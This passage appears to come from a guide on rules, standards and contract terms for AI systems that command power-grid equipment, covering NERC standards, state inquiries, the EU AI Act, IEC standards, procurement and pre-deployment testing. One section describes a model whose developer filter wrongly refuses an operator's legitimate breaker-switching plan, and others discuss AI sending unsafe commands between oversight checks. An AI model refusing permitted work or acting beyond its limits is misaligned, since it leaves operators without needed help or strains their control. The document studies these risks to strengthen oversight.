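The 11 standards in Order No. 919 revise CIP-002 to CIP-011 and CIP-013, mainly to let grid operators use virtualisation, in which one physical computer uses software to act as several. The order took effect on 26 May 2026, but the new standards do not become mandatory until 1 July 2028, the start of the first calendar quarter at least 24 months later. Grid operators may adopt them early, at 6, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect. The first of these dates was in late November 2026, so inspectors now have to ask which version each control room follows.

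One exception in the order could apply to AI. NERC had proposed letting a company depart from certain requirements that its system was incapable of meeting. It gave the example of a "black box" device with few configuration options. The company would have to find and record an equally effective safeguard, but it wouldn't need approval. FERC accepted the exception but found it too loose, so it directed NERC to write clear criteria, make companies report each use, and send FERC an annual summary. NERC had a device with fixed firmware in mind, but a supplier could describe a neural network in the same words. The exception covers only requirements that expressly include it, all of which concern cyber security, so a grid operator can't use it to exempt a model that nobody understands from the rules on running the grid.

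GE Vernova, which makes grid equipment and software, asked FERC to address cloud deployment explicitly, but FERC declined because the subject was outside the scope of the case. Many of the largest language models run in their suppliers' data centres, so a grid operator that wants one of these models to command high-impact equipment has to work out for itself how to apply rules written for its own devices and premises. Running a smaller model on site, as the SEA-IT alarm dashboard does, avoids most of this problem.

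On the same day, FERC approved CIP-003-11, which covers low-impact systems. It adds rules on passwords for remote users and on intrusion detection, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. FERC put the number of affected American companies at 1,673, of which 406 are small. The rule matters for AI because one model may control many small sites, none of which has a high impact alone.

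### Certified operators and real-time assessments

PER-003, one of NERC's personnel standards, requires grid operators to staff their real-time positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. The definition of a system operator begins with "an individual", so an AI system cannot hold one of these positions. But the certified person doesn't have to approve each command. Automatic generation control has changed the output of power stations for decades in control rooms that comply with PER-003, and a learned controller could do the same. The standard ensures that a qualified person is present, but not that this person can tell when the AI is wrong.

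PER-005 requires the grid operator to list the real-time tasks its staff perform, train the staff, and verify that they can do each task. Supervising an AI system would be a new task, but the operator would have six months to verify that staff could do it, and they could supervise the system in the meantime.

The TOP standards govern the operation of the transmission grid. TOP-001 requires the grid operator to act to keep its area reliable and to ensure that a real-time assessment is carried out at least every 30 minutes. The assessment covers the grid as it is now and as it would be after possible contingencies, so it puts the N-1 rule into practice. If it shows that the grid is beyond a limit, the operator must start its plan for getting back within that limit.

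These duties are the firmest legal protection against a badly behaved AI system because they apply to the state of the network, whoever or whatever caused the problem. Their weakness is that assessments can be 30 minutes apart, so a system that redispatches every five minutes could send six rounds of commands between them. Most large control rooms run their contingency analysis more often than the standard requires, but no TOP requirement calls for an assessment of each command.

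TOP-010 requires the grid operator to have a monitor that warns staff when the program that processes alarms has failed. If that program were an AI system, a crash would trigger the warning, but ranking a serious alarm 400th while still running would not.

### The review of automatic schemes

Of NERC's rules, PRC-012 comes closest to requiring approval before an automatic controller goes live. It covers remedial action schemes, which detect a dangerous condition and act without waiting for an operator. A typical scheme might disconnect a power station at once if two lines leading away from it fail, so that the remaining lines don't overload.

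Before putting a new or functionally modified scheme into service, the owner must submit the design to the reliability coordinator, the body that oversees reliability across a wide area. The coordinator has four months to review it unless the two agree on another schedule, and the owner must resolve any reliability problem the coordinator finds. Except in schemes with limited impact, the failure of a single component must not stop the scheme from working, and the grid must stay within set bounds if a component fault triggers the scheme by mistake. Once the scheme is in service, the owner must analyse each operation within 120 days and test the scheme every six years, or every twelve if its impact is limited. A planning body re-evaluates it at least every five years.

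An inspector would want an AI controller to meet much of what PRC-012 requires. It is less clear that the standard applies to one, because NERC defines a remedial action scheme as one designed to detect "predetermined" conditions. Engineers write down the triggers of a conventional scheme, but a controller trained by reinforcement learning works out its own, so its owner could argue that nobody predetermined them. The wording allows this argument, though it would be odd for a controller to escape review because its triggers were harder to state. The definition also excludes several kinds of ordinary control, including automatic generation control and some local voltage controllers.

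The review also suits systems that rarely change. If a coordinator took the full four months over each version, it could review only three a year, but some algorithms need retraining whenever the network's layout changes. Engineers can test all 1,024 input combinations of a conventional scheme with ten on/off inputs, but they can't test every combination for a learned controller that reads hundreds of continuous measurements. A grid operator can still put its AI controller through the PRC-012 process voluntarily, and the part on accidental operation is worth applying to any system that can open a breaker.

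### State regulators have started by asking questions

States regulate local distribution, and New York is the earliest clear example of a state overseeing utilities' use of AI. On 17 September 2026, its Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations. The first reports were due within 60 days, with further reports due twice a year (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026).

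The order requires utilities to disclose their uses of AI along with their policies and procedures, and the commission will evaluate those procedures against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks". This is a legal duty to report, and the order adds no new technical requirements. The commission published no findings with the order because the order opened the inquiry. The article on it in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* has "audits" in its headline, which overstates what the order has done so far. The commission intends to use the utilities' answers to decide what further regulation is needed.

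Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. Read literally, that might include automatic generation control and much other conventional software. Such a broad definition does little harm in an inventory, and it stops utilities from leaving out a system by calling it analytics. In a rule that limited what AI may do, however, the same definition would cover equipment that has worked safely for decades.

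The uses the companies have described are mostly low-risk. Con Edison told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. The regulators were still concerned about "functional brittleness" (failure in unfamiliar conditions), fabricated answers and cyber attacks. Brittleness is the right concern for AI that controls a grid. The inventories should at least show whether any utility lets AI do more than advise.

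Connecticut may open a similar inquiry. Its attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator in October to examine each AI system, the level of human oversight and the protocols for its use, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). The attorney general said that utilities were certainly using AI but the extent was not public. The petition places no duty on the utilities unless the regulator acts on it.

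### When the EU counts a grid AI as high-risk

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market or puts one into service there, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity.

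High-risk classification therefore depends on what counts as a safety component. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), issued in May, the European Commission interprets the term narrowly. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would lead to injury or damage. It may do so by detecting danger, finding overdue maintenance, preventing harm, limiting it or mitigating its consequences. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, also lists controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function. Systems that only inform, organise or optimise do not qualify.

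McCann FitzGerald also gives the draft's examples for electricity. An AI system is high-risk if it looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor critical functions such as load distribution, stability or shutdown, or if it is used to protect a site's perimeter. A system that forecasts demand to optimise the grid is not high-risk as long as something else handles the core safety functions. A system used only for cyber security is not high-risk either.

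Of the functions in the previous section, the draft excludes load forecasting from the high-risk category. Alarm sorting is probably high-risk, because it helps to detect dangerous situations. Load shedding to prevent a collapse also looks like a protective function. The classification of redispatch depends on why the system changes the output of power stations. Relieving overloaded lines protects equipment and may be high-risk, but saving money is optimisation and may not be. The same model could send the same commands in both cases, and a mistake would do the same damage.

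The draft focuses mainly on the good a system is meant to do, which is a serious flaw if the aim is to control dangerous commands. A grid operator has to consider the harm the system could do. An optimiser with authority over 30 power stations can do more harm than an anomaly detector that only raises an alert.

The Act can arguably be read more widely. As adopted in 2024, it defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function *or* one whose failure endangers people or property. Under the second part of that definition, an optimiser whose failure would cause such danger could qualify even if nobody bought it for protection. However, a recital of the same text described safety components of infrastructure as systems that are not necessary for it to function, which would seem to exclude the main dispatch program. A buyer relying on either passage should check it against the text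 as amended in July 2026. The European Commission's reading in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) doesn't settle the matter, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

The draft guidelines are also hard to apply to blackouts. Their test focuses on the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and in an example about road traffic they treat an effect on the availability of a service as insufficient. But when protection works properly, a blackout may leave the lines and transformers intact while people die because heating or medical equipment has lost power. The Commission cites large-scale danger to life as the reason for regulating infrastructure AI at all, and by safety grid operators mostly mean continuous supply. The final guidelines should therefore include a blackout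 example.

A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person is kept in the loop. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that under the draft only the intended purpose counts. The Act exempts narrow supporting tasks, but McCann FitzGerald expects this to matter little here, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than support. The firm also reads the draft as covering only systems used by companies that their government has designated as "critical entities" under a separate EU directive, so an identical system at a small distribution company could be exempt. Companies need not tell their suppliers whether they have been designated, and may instead require compliance in the purchase documents.

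### The duties, and who checks them

High-risk status brings the duties in Articles 8 to 27. The July 2026 amendment moved the deadlines and simplified some procedures, but left the core requirements unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. In the Act as adopted, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, has to:

- run a risk management process for the life of the system and control the quality of the training data
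- write technical documentation and design the system to keep logs
- state how accurate the system is, and make it robust against errors and attacks
- design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it.

As the deployer, the grid operator must follow the system's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs. A grid operator that builds its own system, or substantially modifies one it bought, takes on the provider's duties too. A provider must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure involving its system within two days of learning of it.

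Some of these duties in the EU AI Act would directly help a control room. Human oversight under Article 14 includes a function that stops the system in a safe state. This is hard to achieve on a grid, because an AI system that stops halfway through a switching sequence may leave the network unsafe. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, but the Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy for a redispatch system or the number of storms it must be tested in.

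Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act as adopted, providers of infrastructure AI assess their own systems by internal control. They don't need a notified body, the independent assessor that EU law requires for many dangerous products. The provider must sign a declaration and keep the evidence, and faces fines if the declaration is false. A market surveillance authority can ask to see the file, but it will usually ask after something has gone wrong. A buyer who wants independent testing before the system goes live has to arrange it.

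Retraining creates the same difficulty under the Act as under CIP-010, though the Act at least addresses it. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the provider planned them and described them in the original documentation. Providers therefore have a reason to specify beforehand how far retraining may alter the model.

### The postponement to December 2027

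These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that legislators wanted to allow for late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They chose a fixed date, which will not move if the standards are delayed further.

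Systems already in use before that date stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A grid operator could therefore install a high-risk system in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting the new duties. According to Legal 500, the recitals apply the design-change test to the type and model, not each installed copy, so copies of an unchanged product sold after that date may also be exempt. Installing early to avoid the duties would be a poor choice, because the operator would have to forgo significant design changes to keep the exemption, and a learned controller on a changing grid is likely to need some.

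In the meantime, other EU law binds grid operators. The regulation on system operation, in force since 2017, requires transmission operators to follow the N-1 rule and to train and certify their control-room staff. A 2024 regulation sets cyber security rules for cross-border electricity flows. Like NERC's standards, these rules apply whether a person, a fixed program or an AI system issues the command.

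### Functional safety: IEC 61508

Engineers in other industries use IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for electronic systems and software that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a boiler before it bursts. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and NERC's standards do not require it.

The standard has four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, the lowest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours on average, and each higher level is ten times stricter. Proving even the lowest level by trial alone takes a long time. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

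P = e^(−λT)

To be 95% confident that the dangerous failure rate λ is below 1 in 100,000 hours, the trial must run without a dangerous failure until P, the probability of such a run at that rate, falls to 5%. This happens when λT is about 3, so the trial time T is about 300,000 hours, or 34 years. Ten controllers could finish in under three and a half years, but only if their experience were independent and included the rare conditions that matter, so running ten copies through the same mild winter would add little evidence.

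IEC 61508 relies heavily on how engineers build the software. They trace each safety requirement through the design to the code and its tests. They can't do this with a neural network, because no particular number inside it corresponds to a requirement. The 2010 edition's only mention of AI recommends against using it for fault correction above the lowest safety integrity level.

In 2024 the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It sorts uses of AI partly by their relation to the safety function. The AI may perform that function itself, it may stay outside the function but affect how often it has to act, or it may be separated so well that it cannot affect safety. A redispatch system can fall into the second group, because its mistakes can overload lines and make relays trip. For a grid,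 this classification supports leaving the protective function to simple relays. The report contains guidance, not requirements, so no supplier can certify a product against it. In 2025 the two organisations were still drafting a fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A buyer should check whether it has been published, and treat any earlier claim that an AI product is "certified to IEC 61508" as a claim about the hardware or the conventional code around the model.

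### Industrial security: IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, with separate parts for owners, service companies and product makers. The owner divides its control systems into zones with similar security needs and controls the connections between them. The owner also gives each zone a target security level from 1, which protects against accidental misuse, to 4, which protects against skilled attackers with large resources.

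IEC 62443 suits an AI system well in one respect, because it lets a grid operator put the AI in its own zone with a single connection to the control system, through the command gate. If an attacker takes over the model, the gate still limits what reaches the breakers. Unlike IEC 61508, the series also lets a supplier obtain a meaningful certificate now, for example for how it develops and patches its software.

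The series, however, focuses on unauthorised commands. An AI system could send a harmful command through the approved connection, with valid credentials and in the correct format, without breaching any security controls. The series is also voluntary, although regulators and buyers often refer to it.

### Guidance, frameworks and what compliance proves

The joint guidance from CISA and its partner agencies creates no legal duty. An American grid operator could ignore its warning against letting language models make safety decisions and still comply with every NERC standard described above. The guidance may gain some force indirectly, since a buyer can write it into a contract, a state commission can use it as a yardstick, and a court considering negligence after a blackout might ask why the operator disregarded the advice of nine agencies. But it sets no criteria for passing, so an operator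 that wanted to comply could not prove that it had.

AAIGF-E, an AI governance framework published in the journal *Smart Cities* in 2026, maps 111 controls to five existing references. According to the paper, complying with those references does not show that an AI system is safe to act on a grid. The rules described here support that claim. A grid operator could buy an AI agent under an approved supplier plan, run it on patched computers and assign a certified operator to monitor it, and the agent could still order the wrong breaker to open. More controls would not be enough to change this, because the missing evidence is about how a particular system behaves on a particular network.

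The table sets out the position in December 2026. "Bulk grid" means the part of the American network that section 215 covers.

| Duty | Source | Binding? | Gap for an AI system that issues commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the computers that run the grid | NERC CIP series | Yes, on the bulk grid | Covers intrusion, not bad decisions; cloud use unresolved |
| Record, authorise and check changes | CIP-010 | Yes, for high- and medium-impact systems | Unclear whether retraining counts; no test of behaviour |
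| Assess suppliers' cyber risks | CIP-013 | Yes, for high- and medium-impact systems | Training data and model failures not covered |
| Employ certified, trained operators | PER-003, PER-005 | Yes, on the bulk grid | No approval of each command; up to six months to verify new skills |
| Assess the grid every 30 minutes and correct breaches of limits | TOP-001 | Yes, on the bulk grid | Many commands can pass between assessments |
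| Submit automatic schemes for review before use | PRC-012 | Yes, if the scheme meets NERC's definition | Learned triggers may not count as "predetermined" |
| Report all uses of AI | New York order | Yes, for the utilities it covers | Disclosure only |
| Manage risk, keep logs, provide human oversight | EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From 2 December 2027 | Optimisers may be exempt; provider assesses itself |
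| Show that safety functions rarely fail | IEC 61508 | Only through a law or contract | No settled way to apply it to a neural network |
| Separate and protect control systems | IEC 62443 | Only through a law or contract | An authorised command can still be wrong |
| Limit AI's active control of OT | Joint guidance of December 2025 | No | No pass mark |
| Apply 111 governance controls | AAIGF-E | No | Evidence about the particular system and grid still needed |

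## Buying the system: specification, supplier evidence and contract terms

No rule sets a test that an AI system must pass before it controls a grid, so the grid operator has to set its own. The operator has the most leverage before it signs the contract, while it can still demand evidence and refuse to buy. After signing, it has to rely on the contract's terms.

### What the specification has to state

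A specification should describe the function narrowly enough to test. An engineer can test whether a system relieves overloaded lines by changing the output of 30 named power stations, but not whether it "optimises the grid with AI". The specification should also fix the delegation level and require the supplier to enforce it technically. A system bought to give advice should have no password or connection that would let it send commands. Otherwise, a later update could let it act without the grid operator having decided to allow it.

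The operating envelope is the written set of grid conditions that the tests cover and in which the system may act. It might require total demand between 8 and 22 GW, no more than two major lines out of service, and fresh measurements from at least 95% of substations. A conventional program should check these conditions, because a learned model may not detect when conditions differ from those it was trained on.

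The specification should state a maximum response time as well as an average. An average of two seconds is little use if one answer in a hundred takes two minutes, especially if the slow answers come during storms.

Failure rates need numbers too, and official advice is weak on this point. The generator example from CISA and its partner agencies sets numerical targets for savings and an 80% limit on network bandwidth use, but gives no number for "reliable predictive failure detection" or for false alarms.

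### Making "the system shall be reliable" testable

Suppose a grid operator wants to buy the redispatch system from the earlier example, which acts under supervision and proposes new commands every five minutes. The draft specification requires that "the system shall be reliable". A supplier could claim that a server that never crashes meets this requirement, and nobody could prove the claim wrong.

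The grid operator can start from the harm it is willing to accept, say one unsafe command reaching the grid every ten years. The system makes 288 proposals a day, or 105,120 a year. Suppose the command gate stops 99 out of every 100 unsafe ones. If p is the share of proposals that are unsafe, the number getting through each year is

105,120 × p × 0.01

Setting this equal to 0.1 gives p of about 0.000095, which the grid operator can round to 1 in 10,000. The calculation assumes that the gate catches every kind of mistake equally well, which won't be true if the gate uses the same data as the AI.

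A yearly average would hide the worst problem. Suppose that storms take up 1% of the year, or about 1,050 proposals, and that the system is wrong once in 100 times during storms and never otherwise. Its average is then exactly 1 in 10,000, so it passes, although it makes about ten unsafe proposals a year and all of them come in storms. The limit therefore has to apply to each type of condition separately. The finished requirement could read:

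> In each of four conditions (normal operation, storms, planned line outages and missing measurements), no more than 1 in 10,000 proposals shall take the grid beyond an operating limit, either immediately or after any single credible contingency. The grid operator shall check this with its own power-flow program, using scenarios the supplier has not seen. All proposals count, including those the command gate blocks.

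This covers unsafe commands only. The other meanings of "reliable" need their own limits, and the numbers here are again illustrations.

| Failure | Limit | How the grid operator measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Late answer | No more than 1 in 1,000 proposals takes over 30 seconds, and never two in a row | Time from arrival of the measurements to the proposal |
| Missed remedy | No more than 1 in 100 overloads that the existing dispatch program can relieve | Run both systems on the same scenarios |
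| Acting outside the envelope | None | Simulate a breach of each condition and check that commands stop within one cycle |

The number of scenarios needed to prove such rates should be settled at the testing stage. If a supplier objects that it has too little storm data to promise anything about storms, the operating envelope should exclude storms.

### Buying, building or adapting

CISA and its partners ask owners to compare three ways of getting an AI system. Buying a finished product is usually the fastest, and earlier customers will have found some of its faults. The agencies also say the existing OT supplier should agree with the choice. This is sensible because that supplier may refuse to support its control system once another company's software sends commands through it.

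Building the system in-house gives the grid operator complete control over the design, and no outside company can change the model. However, the operator then needs specialists for as long as the system runs, and a separate team to test it so that the people who built it aren't judging their own work.

The third option is to have a supplier adapt an existing product. This is probably best for most grid operators when the function issues commands, since a generic model isn't trained on their network and few operators could build their own. But retraining the model on the buyer's data weakens the supplier's evidence, because the old tests were run on a different model. The buyer should ask for new test records.

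### Evidence to demand before award

CISA's *Priority Considerations for Operational Technology Owners and Operators When Purchasing Digital Products* (2025) lists questions about ordinary security that buyers can ask suppliers of controllers and operator screens, but a machine-learning system requires further evidence.

Knowing where the training data came from lets the buyer check whether the data include the conditions in the operating envelope, and how much of the data came from a simulator. It doesn't tell the buyer what the model learned, because a model trained on data from 50 real storms might still handle the next one badly.

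Suppliers should also list the conditions in which the system is known to fail, with its rates of false alarms and missed events. CISA and its partners advise comparing false alarms with how often the real event occurs, because when the event is rare, even an accurate system can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a system detects 99% of failing transformers and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones, and 1 transformer in 1,000 is failing. Among 1,000 transformers, it will raise about one correct alarm and ten false ones. The supplier can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy although more than 90% of the alarms are wrong. The list of known failures will omit any the supplier hasn't found, and an empty list probably means the supplier hasn't looked hard enough.

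Test records show which version the supplier tested, in which scenarios, and with which operating system and communication protocols. The buyer should ask for all test runs, including failed ones, because a supplier that ran 20 series of tests could otherwise show only the best. Even complete records are weak evidence of how the system will behave on a network the supplier has never modelled.

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. If one of them turns out to have a flaw, the buyer can quickly see whether its own system is affected. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) covers all software, including AI and cloud services, and advises buyers to request these lists. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for AI. These add the models,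 their training methods and known limitations, and the source of each dataset, including how the developer made any synthetic data.

The most useful addition for a grid operator is the model's hash, a short code calculated from the model file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, so the operator can recalculate it and confirm that the installed model is the one it tested. The operator needs the file to do this. The G7 elements allow the entry "unknown" where whoever compiles the list has no access to the file, but a buyer should not accept that entry for a system that issues commands.

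A bill of materials cannot show that the system makes good decisions. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's performance indicators cover things like uptime, response time and resistance to manipulation, but not whether the system opens the right breaker. The group considered including the system's level of autonomy and decided against it, so the buyer has to state the delegation level in the specification. The group also warns that a bill of materials alone is not sufficient for security.

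The supplier should state where the model runs and which outside services it contacts. The buyer needs this to know whose laws apply to its data and which connections could fail. The supplier's data-flow diagram may be wrong or out of date, but the buyer can check it in a laboratory by disconnecting the system from the internet and seeing what stops working.

### A standard clause and its critics

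CIP-013 requires American grid operators to plan for suppliers' cyber risks but leaves the contract terms to the operators. Negotiations over a US government clause on AI purchases give some idea of which terms suppliers will resist. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and revised it in June. It issued the final clause on 28 September, and the clause took effect on 19 October. The clause covers only GSA purchases of language-model systems that handle government data, so it does not apply to most grid operators, but they can borrow its wording.

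Many of these came from suppliers that build products on another company's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) set out these suppliers' case in detail on behalf of government contractors. The coalition has an interest in keeping contractors' duties light, but its account of how little such suppliers control is plausible, and a grid operator should find it more worrying than reassuring.

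### The terms in the joint guidance

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners advises owners to negotiate for explicit details of the AI in OT products. Without these details, a grid operator could unknowingly acquire a learned function, in a new device or a later update, and never test it. Suppliers will object that "AI" is too broad a term and that the details are trade secrets. The coalition asked GSA to exclude AI features embedded in commercial products. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the final clause exempts functions that are incidental to the product. A grid operator shouldn't copy this exemption, because a learned function can be a small part of a relay and still open a breaker. It could instead require a list of all learned functions that can affect a command, a setting or an alarm, which would address the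 objection about breadth without requiring the supplier's code.

The supplier should also notify its customers when it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Otherwise, a fault the supplier learned about from one grid operator may harm another. The guidance sets no deadline. The final GSA clause allows 72 hours for reporting material violations and security incidents, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. A redispatch system that acts every five minutes would send 864 rounds of commands in that time. A few hours is more appropriate for faults that could produce an unsafe command.

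Suppliers fear that short deadlines will force them to report trivial problems. The coalition made this complaint about the June draft, which required notice of "any known non-adherence", however minor. Suppliers also fear that each report will count as an admission of fault. A grid operator can meet both concerns by limiting urgent notices to dangerous problems and agreeing that a notice is not an admission of fault.

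The contract can also limit the supplier's use of operational data, such as network diagrams and operating sequences, which would help an attacker plan a blackout. CISA and its partners warn that data used in training may stay in the model in statistical form. They recommend a policy covering where the data stay, how they are transmitted, and how the supplier encrypts and stores them. The supplier will probably object that it needs customers' data to improve its product, and this has some merit. The coalition pointed out that a ban on using automatic error reports could stop a supplier from fixing a defect for all its customers. The contract could allow the supplier to use fault reports for repairs, with network details removed, but forbid training on operational data without written permission.

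The guidance only tells owners to ask whether the product can work on their premises or without a continuous internet connection. The contract should require it to do so, for example by specifying 72 hours of normal operation with the connection cut. A storm can bring down communication lines together with power lines, and a failure at the supplier's data centre could disable the AI at many grid operators at once. Suppliers may object that the largest models need hardware that no control room has. That may be true, and the grid operator should then choose a smaller model or limit the system to work that can wait. Suppliers may also say that they can't provide remote support without a connection, but staff can open a temporary one when they need it.

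The last of these terms lets the grid operator disable AI features. Without it, control-room staff who want to stop the AI could also lose the ordinary alarm display or dispatch program. The supplier may say that the functions depend on each other and that it can't guarantee performance with some of them off. The grid operator can accept a weaker guarantee for those periods, but it should insist that staff can switch off each AI function themselves and that the supplier cannot switch it back on remotely. GSA strengthened its own right to disable AI features. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the June draft allowed suspension until the supplier had dealt with performance problems, while the final clause allows it "at any time".

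### Terms the guidance leaves open

A grid operator needs a veto over changes to the model, because its test results apply only to the version it tested. The guidance does not give buyers one. GSA's clause is weaker on this point. Its March draft asked suppliers to make a reasonable effort to offer the new model alongside the old one for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. Buyers would have time to look at the new version but could not insist on keeping the old one.

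Suppliers will object that they can't maintain a separate version for each customer and that they must be free to fix security holes quickly. The second objection is serious, because an unpatched system is also dangerous. The contract can treat the model file separately from the conventional code around it and provide a fast route for security patches that leave the model unchanged. If an urgent fix changes the model, the grid operator can run on its fallback until it approves the new version.

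The supplier should keep every version that has run on the grid, together with its settings, or deposit copies with an independent custodian. The grid operator may have to go back to an old version if an update performs badly, and investigators may have to replay the decisions that led to an accident. The March draft of the GSA clause required suppliers to preserve logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, which is too short for a grid. The official inquiry into the North American blackout of August 2003 published its final report almost eight months later. Suppliers will mention the cost of storage, which is small compared with the cost of a blackout. They will also mention the risk that old versions contain known security flaws, but a version kept only for investigation can stay off the network.

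Auditors and investigators also need access to the system itself. Without it, a grid operator might know that the AI sent a wrong command but not whether it would do so again. Suppliers usually object that access would expose their trade secrets. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft expressly protected source code, model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and trade secrets from disclosure. Investigators can still learn a lot if they can run the exact version of the system on scenarios of their choice and read its complete logs. The March draft gave the government a similar right to run its own automated tests on the system in use, although on a grid those tests should run on a copy.

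Liability is harder to settle because the possible damage far exceeds the price. Suppose a system costs $4 million and a wrong command cuts off 1,000 MW of demand for four hours. If each megawatt-hour of lost supply costs customers $10,000, the damage is $40 million. GSA's final clause limits liability for the cost of removing the system to 25% of the order when the government terminates the contract for cause. If a similar cap applied to all damages, this supplier would pay $1 million of the $40 million.

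Suppliers will refuse unlimited liability, and few of them could pay such claims. The coalition argued that a contractor should be liable only for failures connected to its own configuration, action or omission. This is reasonable between supplier and buyer, because a grid operator that runs the system outside its operating envelope should bear the consequences. But a supplier that chose the underlying model should also answer for that choice. One workable division makes the supplier pay, up to a cap, if the system exceeds its agreed failure rates inside the envelope, and removes the cap if the supplier secretly changed the model or concealed a known fault. Liability terms are useful mainly because they give the supplier a reason to test the system and disclose faults and changes. They do not reduce the duties the grid operator owes its regulator.

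Exit terms protect the grid operator if the supplier goes bankrupt, raises its prices or performs badly. The supplier should return operational data, logs and settings in a format that other products can read, and support the old system during a transition of perhaps a year. The grid operator also needs a lasting licence to use an adapted model, because even if it owns the adaptation, it cannot use it without the right to run the underlying model. GovConExec's *CISA Issues Guidance on Procuring OT Products With Secure-by-Design Principles* reports similar advice to choose products that use open standards, which make it easier to change suppliers.

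The coalition objected to providing free migration help and to revealing proprietary data structures. It also said suppliers could not delete every backup immediately, because copies expire on a fixed cycle and the law may require some to be kept. A grid operator can pay for non-standard migration work and accept a deadline for deleting backups, but it should bar the supplier from deleting evidence about past incidents while an investigation is open. Deleting files won't remove their information from a model the supplier has already trained on them, so the limits on training have to apply from the first day.

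### Products built on a general-purpose model

These terms are hardest to enforce when the supplier doesn't control the model. A company might sell a switching assistant built on a language model that another company developed and a third hosts. The June draft of the GSA clause distinguished four roles in such a supply chain: the developer, the operator that hosts the model, the integrator that adapts it, and the service provider that delivers the finished product. The grid operator may have a contract with only the service provider.

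The developer can change the model without asking anyone further down the supply chain. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wrote that large developers offer standard terms that customers cannot negotiate, and that a contractor will often not know about a change unless the developer publishes it. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that under the final clause suppliers may be responsible for meeting the requirements even when they don't control the model. That would let the buyer hold the supplier responsible, but it wouldn't prevent the change. A supplier's promise to seek the buyer's consent also does little to protect the buyer if the supplier learns of an update only when the developer announces it publicly.

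A developer can also restrict what the model will do. For example, a new filter against cyber attacks might wrongly flag a plan to open several breakers as preparation for sabotage, causing the model to refuse to help just when an operator needs the plan. The March draft was meant to forbid refusals based on a supplier's own policies. A grid operator can address this more simply by stating in the specification that a refusal counts as a failure, and testing for it.

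Access can also end for reasons unrelated to the grid. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, an order in early 2026 required all US federal agencies to stop using technology from the AI developer Anthropic after its dispute with the Department of Defense over permitted uses. Such an order could directly affect a control room, because the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the high-voltage grid in the American Northwest, is a federal agency.

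The best protection is a copy of the model that runs on the grid operator's own computers under a licence the developer cannot revoke. The grid operator can check its hash and keep it unchanged until a replacement has passed the tests. This usually means using an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the model file), which may be less capable than the best hosted models. The grid operator or its supplier also has to maintain it. These drawbacks are acceptable for a narrow task, which seldom needs the most capable model.

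If only a hosted model is suitable, the supplier should obtain a commitment from the developer to keep a fixed version available for a stated period. A single grid operator is unlikely to get this commitment, but many together might. The coalition suggested that GSA negotiate terms with the developers itself and publish a list of accepted models, and an industry body could do the same for grid operators. Until a supplier can show such a commitment, a product whose model may change without the grid operator's consent should be limited to advice, and the control room should be able to work without it.

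## Testing before any connection to the live grid

Once the grid operator has a fixed copy of the model, it can test the model without letting any command reach real grid equipment. It makes sense to start with historical replay, which is the cheapest test, because a fault found there costs far less to fix than one found on a hardware bench. The next steps are simulation, a digital twin, and then real control hardware wired to a simulated grid. These tests come before shadow operation, in which the system runs on live data but nobody executes its commands.

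### Historical replay

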